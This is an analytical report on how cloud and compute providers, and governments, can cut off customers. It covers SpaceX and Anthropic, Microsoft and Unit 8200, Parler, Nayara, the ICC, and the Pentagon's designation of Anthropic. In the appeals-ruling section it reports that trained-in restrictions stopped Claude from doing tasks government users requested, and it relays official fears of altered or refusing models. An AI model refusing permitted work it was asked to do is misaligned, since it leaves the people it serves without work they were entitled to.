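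A permanent doubling of SpaceX's price looks hard for Anthropic to sustain, and a tripling harder. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. If SpaceX's chips earned that average, doubling their price would cut the revenue per dollar spent on them to 86 cents. They may well earn less than average, because short-term capacity costs Anthropic more than its long contracts do. Anthropic might still pay the higher price for a few months to avoid losing customers, and in a severe shortage it could raise its own prices.

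SpaceX's threat would also have to be credible, so someone else would have to want the machines. Google's contract is some evidence of that demand. It works out to about $8,400 a month per GPU, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic under the June terms. But the chips Google rents are mostly at Colossus 2 and probably newer, so the gap doesn't show that Colossus 1 would rent for twice its current price.

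If Anthropic left, SpaceX would also lose rent for every month the building sat empty. A new tenant paying double Anthropic's rent would make up for each empty month in one month, but a tenant paying only 20% more would take five months.

Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's income would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap. He had made much the same point in June, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, saying that the deal might end or continue at a lower, equal or higher price.

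SpaceX would benefit from a shortage of computing power if limits on construction or a lack of credit for neoclouds made Anthropic's other suppliers deliver late. Musk claims that debt markets have almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He also says Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*), but because SpaceX rents out computing power, he has an interest in making demand sound high.

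A surplus favours Anthropic, which could give notice itself and ask for a discount. The falling rental prices and unsold servers of late November suggest a surplus, at least for now. The political argument also weakens SpaceX's position to some extent, because Deutsche Bank analysts warned that its own planned capacity in Texas might be late. Musk says SpaceX can open a data center in eight or nine months, while competitors take two and a half years. If so, a long shortage is less likely unless SpaceX stops building.

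### What protects Anthropic from its landlord

Anthropic's best protection is capacity elsewhere, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can give notice before most of it is ready. Amazon was due to add nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the agreement with Google and Broadcom only starts to deliver in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. The SpaceX capacity costs about four-fifths as much, but it probably supplies less computing than that ratio suggests because each unit is more expensive.

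Ninety days is enough time for Anthropic to move its software, but not to build a replacement data center. Claude already runs on Nvidia GPUs at other sites, so engineers wouldn't have to adapt it to a new kind of chip. Since Anthropic uses the capacity mainly to serve customers, losing it would probably mean tighter usage limits rather than an abandoned training run. Anthropic doubled some limits for its coding product on the day it announced the deal, and it might have to reverse such increases. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

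SpaceX also needs the rent. Anthropic reportedly supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion of $14.6 billion, and overtook the US government as its largest customer. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, Anthropic's full rent would raise that share to about 49%. SpaceX has already bought the chips, so its main running cost is electricity, and switching the chips off would lose it far more income than it saved.

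This protection is weakest in a compute shortage, when Anthropic would need it most, because SpaceX could replace Anthropic's rent with another tenant's. In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because compute was so scarce. SpaceX also has no known stake in Anthropic, unlike Amazon and Google, which would damage their own investments if they harmed the company.

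Anthropic would have little legal recourse if SpaceX ended the contract with proper notice. SpaceX told the regulator that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". Neither side needs a reason, so leaving would not be a breach. American competition law generally lets companies choose their customers, with narrow exceptions for monopolists, and SpaceX owns too little of the world's compute to look like one. Anthropic would have a much better case if SpaceX switched off the machines before the notice period ended. It could seek damages or an emergency court order, though either might come too late for customers who had already lost access.

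Musk also claimed in May that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". It's unclear whether the contract says this, and SpaceX argued that it didn't have to file the agreements publicly. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harm. After March 2027, such a clause would add little to the ordinary right to exit. It would matter if it let SpaceX cut off the compute before then or with less than 90 days' notice, as other cloud providers have sometimes done when they objected to a customer's conduct.

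In May, Musk also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", The Next Web reported. In July he wrote that he would never cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He compared the arrangement to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites, saying that SpaceX doesn't raise prices or impose unfair terms on those customers. The launch business is relevant evidence, but Musk's posts are not a contract, and he changed his mind about Anthropic within three months. The investor Gene Munster gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk mostly to Musk.

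Government action could interrupt Anthropic's supply of computing power without targeting the company. Willison notes that the gas turbines at Colossus 1 initially ran without Clean Air Act permits. An order to shut down turbines like these could cut power to the chips Anthropic rents.

### Owning chips without enough users

xAI avoided dependence on a cloud company by building its own data centers, but that didn't bring it customers. The quality of its models doesn't fully explain this. In July Musk called Anthropic the leader in AI, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the new Grok 4.5 as the best model from any other developer.

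The rental business now competes with Grok for chips. SpaceX makes more than half its money from renting out computing power, according to *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026), while Musk has sidelined projects such as Grok Imagine and told engineers they can be fired for wasting GPUs. At Google's price, an experiment that occupies 10,000 GPUs for a month costs SpaceX about $84 million in lost rent. Anthropic also has to ration its chips, but SpaceX's researchers have to justify using chips that the company could lease to a rival.

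SpaceX relieved Anthropic's shortage of computing power at a critical time, and it can offer its next available building to whichever lab it prefers. But Anthropic has other suppliers, and SpaceX doesn't decide what Anthropic trains. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* therefore overstates Musk's power when it compares him to a player who can't win a game but can decide who does.

Musk says he will "never give up" on competing, and the exit clause lets SpaceX take its chips back if it needs them for Grok. A lab that only rents has no chips of its own to take back. But Colossus 1 was already awkward to use for training in 2026, and its chips will be older by the time SpaceX wants them back. The newer chips at Colossus 2 matter more for Grok, and SpaceX has started renting those out too.

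## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: when a cloud provider cuts off a customer

SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic without a reason, but it has to give 90 days' notice. Ordinary cloud contracts let a provider act much faster if it decides that a customer has broken its rules. In the best documented recent example, in September 2025, Microsoft disabled access to some storage and AI services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

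### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation into Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud. They reported that the unit had used Azure since 2022 to store millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, and that the recordings had influenced military operations, including airstrikes (Arab News, *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud*). Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that the unit used Azure because it had concluded that its own infrastructure couldn't hold an entire population's calls.

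The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a syndicated Guardian report. The project began after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021. Microsoft says Nadella didn't know the unit was using Azure to store intercepted calls.

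### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, announcing in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). It also admitted that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

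The Guardian's report made a more specific allegation, so Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. They found evidence that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither the company nor its lawyers opened the customer's files.

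Records like these can show how much storage a customer rents and where, but not whether the files are intercepted calls or army payrolls, so the investigators needed the journalists' account to make sense of them. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. The barrier he described was a promise to customers, which doesn't mean Microsoft was technically unable to look.

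*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior managers at Microsoft worried that some staff in Israel hadn't been fully open with headquarters. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the human rights institute IHRB, goes further and says that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. That is plausible, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed it. The head of its Israeli business and several other managers left in 2026, and the published summary doesn't mention them.

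### What it turned off, and what the unit did next

Microsoft relied on its acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services. It said its terms prohibit "uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilian populations". It didn't claim that the ministry had broken a particular law. On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, but decided for itself whether the answer was good enough.

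Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. A campaigner complained to SiliconANGLE (2025) that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for a single unit.

By then the recordings had probably gone. The Irish Examiner reports that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon didn't comment. If the transfer took five days, it needed an average speed of

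8,000 terabytes × 8 ÷ 432,000 seconds ≈ 0.15 terabits per second,

or about 150 gigabits per second. That is a lot for an office but manageable between large data centers. The unit had seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement, so even a much slower connection would have been enough.

Military officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up its data and that the army had lost no operational capability, though they had an obvious reason to play down the damage. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported that the restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of a man accused of joining the October 7 attacks. He had asked the court to stop authenticating six recordings that prosecutors wanted to use against him.

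Microsoft has since promised tougher reviews before it signs national security contracts, periodic checks on sensitive projects, and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. These measures seem sensible given how the company found out about Unit 8200's activity, but they still depend on someone noticing misuse and reporting it.

### The clauses that allow a cut-off

A provider's power to suspend a customer usually comes from two parts of the contract. The acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do, often in broad terms. Amazon's and Google's policies, for example, both prohibit activities that cause "serious harm" to people, according to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The suspension clause sets out what the provider may do about a violation and how quickly.

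Amazon used such a clause against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after some of them stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Three days later Amazon told Parler that it would suspend hosting the following night because Parler had no effective process for dealing with posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline and sued Amazon.

Parler argued that it should have had 30 days to fix the problem. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) explains why this argument failed. Parler's 2018 contract did contain a 30-day period, but the next provision let Amazon terminate without that period whenever it had the right to suspend Parler. Amazon could suspend Parler "immediately upon notice" if it determined that Parler was in breach, and Parler didn't deny that some posts broke the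 rules.

Google's standard cloud terms are gentler on paper. They normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy before Google suspends the service, with exceptions for security threats and legal requirements. That might be enough time to delete some files, but Parler couldn't have built a moderation system in a day.

A customer with enough bargaining power can get rid of the clause. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government. According to an investigation republished by The Wire and based on leaked finance ministry documents, the contract forbids the companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use violates their terms. Suspending service would bring a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Google insisted that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to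 Nimbus, but it wouldn't say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

If the documents are accurate, Unit 8200 was planning to move its archive from Microsoft to a provider that had promised not to cut it off. Microsoft's decision would then have lost the company a customer without doing much to stop the surveillance.

### When sanctions prompt the cut-off

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 under its own rules. In two other disputes, it was responding to governments.

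On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft has a large stake. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and cloud services. Nayara complained that it couldn't reach its data despite holding fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It set up temporary email with the Indian company Rediff, but this couldn't recover the messages and files on Microsoft's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

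Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for emergency relief, arguing that neither Indian law nor its contract justified the suspension. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the services by the next hearing two days later. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition but kept the right to return to court. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but the judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

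It is less clear whether Microsoft cut off the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to the news site JusticeInfo, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Brad Smith replied that Microsoft had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

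Both statements can be true, because disconnecting one official isn't the same as ending service to the whole court. Microsoft later had to apologise to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft now says that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that the court decided which users had access. It's unclear how much choice the court had. If Microsoft told the court that an American company couldn't serve a person under sanctions, the court may have removed Khan to protect everyone else's email.

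In 2026, the International Criminal Court decided to stop using systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). European suppliers were vulnerable too. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions.

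On 9 October the United States imposed full sanctions on the International Criminal Court and gave it a six-month ultimatum, according to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Sputnik's *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), relaying a Dutch newspaper, reports that a US Treasury licence issued the same day allows American IT companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no fixed end date. Two weeks earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. The licence permits Microsoft to serve the court but doesn't show whether it does. CNews, Sputnik and Vedomosti are Russian outlets, and the court has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, so their reports deserve some caution.

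### What a customer can do about it

A customer that has lost service can ask a court to order the provider to restore it while the case continues. American courts treat such orders as exceptional. Parler had to show that it would probably win and suffer harm that money couldn't repair, that the balance of fairness favoured it, and that an order would serve the public interest. It fell far short on the first point and weakened its case on the second by admitting that damages could make up for much of the harm.

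Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled ten days after Parler sued. In the meantime, the company had only a bare-bones web page on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). It found another host and came back online in mid-February, after about five weeks.

Suing for damages is slower, and the contract often limits what the customer can win. Amazon's and Google's standard terms generally cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Suppose a company pays $2 million a month and a wrongful suspension costs it $100 million. Under such a cap, it could recover at most $24 million, and possibly far less if most of the $100 million was lost profits.

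The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, mainly makes it easier for customers to leave. Under the Act as adopted, a cloud customer in the EU has to give no more than two months' notice of a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to help it move, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days isn't technically feasible, and has to keep the service running during that time. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch itself, though they can still charge a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

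These rules apply when a customer decides to leave, and don't require a provider to keep serving a customer it has suspended. Another part of the Act may help more. It presumes that certain terms about data are unfair when one company imposes them on another, such as a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A contract that Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated line by line would probably fall outside that protection. The switching rules wouldn't have covered Unit 8200 or Nayara, because they protect only customers in the EU, wherever the servers are.

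### Why cutting off a frontier lab would be different

No cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab because of how the lab used the provider's computers. The US government's dispute with Anthropic differs because the pressure came from the state. A brief suspension or a private threat could have stayed secret, but a provider could hardly hide a long shutdown of a service as widely used as ChatGPT or Claude.

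A cloud provider is much less likely to cut off a frontier AI developer than a customer like Unit 8200, because the developer brings in far more money. IHRB cites a Guardian estimate that Microsoft supplied Israeli intelligence units with about $10 million of engineering support during the war. Unit 8200's storage bills would add to that, but OpenAI brings Microsoft $10 million of revenue roughly every two hours. Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic, which gives it a further reason not to cut the company off.

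Labs probably also have better contracts than Parler did. A customer that commits to spend $100 billion can ask for a long period to fix any breach, and perhaps for a clause that bars suspension, like the one Israel reportedly obtained. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they got such terms.

If a provider cut off a lab anyway, the lab would find it much harder to recover than Unit 8200 did. The unit mainly needed somewhere to put its data. A lab's most valuable data take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which could be moved in about a minute at the speed calculated above. But finding enough chips to run the model could take months or years. Amazon's Indiana campus alone was equal to roughly 40% of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and no other supplier is likely to have that much idle.

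Cutting off a lab would also harm its customers. A hospital or bank that builds software on Claude could lose service because of a dispute it had no part in. A provider could reduce this harm by disabling only specified services, as Microsoft did. For instance, it might suspend the cluster where a lab was training a dangerous model but keep running the machines that answer users. It would first have to find out which cluster that was, probably from the lab's own staff, much as Microsoft relied partly on journalists with sources in Unit 8200.

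### Should companies have this power?

The best argument for letting providers cut off customers is that sometimes nobody else will act. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that intelligence agencies police themselves poorly, especially after a failure like the one before the October 7 attacks. A cloud company can refuse to take part without waiting for a court ruling. The digital rights group EFF wants Google and Amazon to commit to suspending services when the risk of serious harm is credible, even before there is definitive proof.

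Requiring providers to get a court's permission before cutting off a customer would also have drawbacks. Under such a rule, Amazon would have had to continue, days after a riot, to host Parler posts that encouraged violence. Judge Rothstein gave weight to this concern, and she also noted that the constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, not private companies like Amazon.

The first argument against letting companies decide when to cut off customers is that they do it unevenly. Microsoft initially found nothing wrong, then acted against Unit 8200 a few months later, after public exposure and protests by its own employees. Companies may also go further than the law requires when they are afraid of a government. ProcoliX seems to have done this to the ICC, and Nayara accused Microsoft of much the same, calling its reading of the EU sanctions a "dangerous precedent for corporate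 overreach", according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025).

Berger also asks why Microsoft, if it objects to mass surveillance on Azure, should tolerate the same programme in Excel or Windows. He warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones, if those companies can withdraw service at will. He suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions, though he worries about hasty restrictions. Government involvement would do little to reassure the ICC. In *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot", presumably for similar pressure on other bodies.

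Frontier labs face a further problem because their cloud provider often sells a competing model. Parler accused Amazon of favouring Twitter, and the claim failed partly because Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main service. Anthropic could make a more serious accusation if Google suspended it on safety grounds and then sold Gemini to the customers Anthropic could no longer serve. Outsiders would have good reason to doubt Google's safety concern even if it was real.

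A contract could limit this risk while leaving the provider able to cut off a customer. It could require the provider to state its evidence and to let the lab save its work and erase its model weights. Any dispute would go to an outside arbitrator within days, and the provider could suspend service immediately only in an emergency. Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry some of this protection by inviting a response, but Microsoft itself supplied the service, investigated the ministry's use of it and decided the outcome.

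## The US government and Anthropic: state pressure on a lab and its suppliers

Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 on its own initiative, but in February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to make companies cut off Anthropic. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on them for much of its computing power.

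### From contract terms to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

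Hegseth thought a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

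The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth posted his own order on X about an hour later and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation.

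### What contractors had to stop doing

In his post, Hegseth barred any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between its Pentagon contracts and the Indiana campus it runs for Anthropic. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The Pentagon got Claude through Anthropic's partners, so those contractors couldn't have followed both instructions.

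The formal designation was much narrower. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier, as well as subcontracts that use the supplier to do the agency's work.

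Both laws are about what goes into the government's systems. If Amazon used Claude to analyse satellite images for the Pentagon, it would have to replace Claude with another model. But when Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, nothing passes from Anthropic to the Pentagon, so neither designation applies.

| Measure | What it required of contractors | Effect on selling compute to Anthropic | What the courts did |
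|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | End all business with Anthropic | Prohibited it | A California court blocked it in March and ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252 | Keep Anthropic's products out of national security systems | None | The same court struck it down in August |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Keep Anthropic's products out of work for the Pentagon | None | An appeals court in Washington upheld it in September |

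Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban. They asked the California judge, Rita Lin, to assume that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the post, and in March the government refused to accept a court order against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

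### What the suppliers did

For several days, contractors had only Hegseth's post to go on. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted at the time that there was no sign the Pentagon had put it into effect. The cloud companies announced their positions after the formal notice arrived on 4 March.

Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon took the same position. Amazon also said it was helping customers move their Pentagon work to other models. It kept Claude on GovCloud, its service for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon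 ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

All three companies had therefore accepted the narrow restriction and ignored the broad one. Nvidia doesn't resell Claude, so it had no Claude customers to reassure.

The suppliers' later dealings with Anthropic are better evidence than their statements. By November 2026, Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft were about five times as large as all its firm computing commitments at the end of 2025. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also bought more of its shares. Trade groups whose members include Amazon and Google supported Anthropic in court.

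Customers were more nervous. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected minimal impact because it didn't rely on any single AI supplier. A company that can change models this easily has little reason to risk a dispute with the Pentagon, whereas Amazon would have lost a huge customer and damaged its own investment by dropping Anthropic.

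### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under section 4713 must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The other case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. She blocked the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their orders. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for years before the argument became public, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern in that time. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic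 a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation didn't meet the requirements of section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as applying to hidden attacks, not to a company that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

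The judgment cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. The government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### The appeals ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case proceeded. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

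On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas gave two main reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

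The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement between the courts. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. A supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits Section 4713 more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

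The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the difference in statutes can't explain. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. He thought prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

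On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, so Anthropic remained excluded from Pentagon work under section 4713.

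The ruling could also affect the companies that supply Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, says the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A cloud company that reserves the right to suspend a military customer, as Microsoft suspended Unit 8200, might also leave the Pentagon unsure that a service will work when needed. The court didn't rule on such a case, but Amazon and Microsoft now have a reason to soften their suspension clauses before signing Pentagon contracts.

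### Security decision or retaliation?

The government's security argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government had no contrary evidence, and switched to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a secretly altered update.

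A more persuasive argument, which doesn't assume sabotage, is that the military needs to know its tools will work and can't plan properly around a model that may refuse a lawful task. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the Pentagon and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao raised a related worry in May, and that Rao called the model a "fundamental black box".

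Every lab's models are black boxes, though, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The government's other actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) notes that the government threatened both to label Anthropic a risk and to force it to supply its technology. In April, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

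The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the February orders, because protecting military systems didn't require the housing finance agency to drop Claude or Amazon to stop renting out chips. The narrower exclusion is easier to defend, because the Pentagon could reasonably want to keep Claude out of its contractors' weapons software while Anthropic's limits applied. But it might have done that through its contracts, without treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur.

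### Taking two models off the market

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, an action unrelated to the military contract. Brennan Center (2026) describes it as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from Americans too, presumably because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone it serves over the internet. The models became available again on 1 July.

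The order applied to the models but not to the computing power, so Anthropic kept its chips and could use them to run older models or train new ones. An order to Amazon and Google to switch off Anthropic's servers would have stopped both and cut off every customer using an older version of Claude.

Two weeks later, OpenAI was also waiting for government approval to release GPT-5.6 widely, according to Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. This suggests that officials had wider concerns about powerful models, although some people had suspected that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but calls this system arbitrary, because officials acted without clear rules and only after Anthropic had released the model.

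### What the Defense Production Act could do with chips

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president several powers over private industry, most of which Congress has to renew periodically. The most relevant one lets the government place priority orders for national defence, which a company must generally accept and fill before other orders. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so it appears to cover cloud capacity.

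Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to deliver next quarter and has promised 60,000 to Microsoft and 40,000 to CoreWeave. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for 30,000 under the Defense Production Act, Nvidia would have to fill it first, leaving 70,000 for the other two. If Nvidia cut both orders by the same proportion, Microsoft would get 42,000 and CoreWeave 28,000. The Act generally protects a company from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply, so Microsoft and CoreWeave couldn't expect compensation from Nvidia. The government could similarly claim data center capacity that Amazon had promised to Anthropic.

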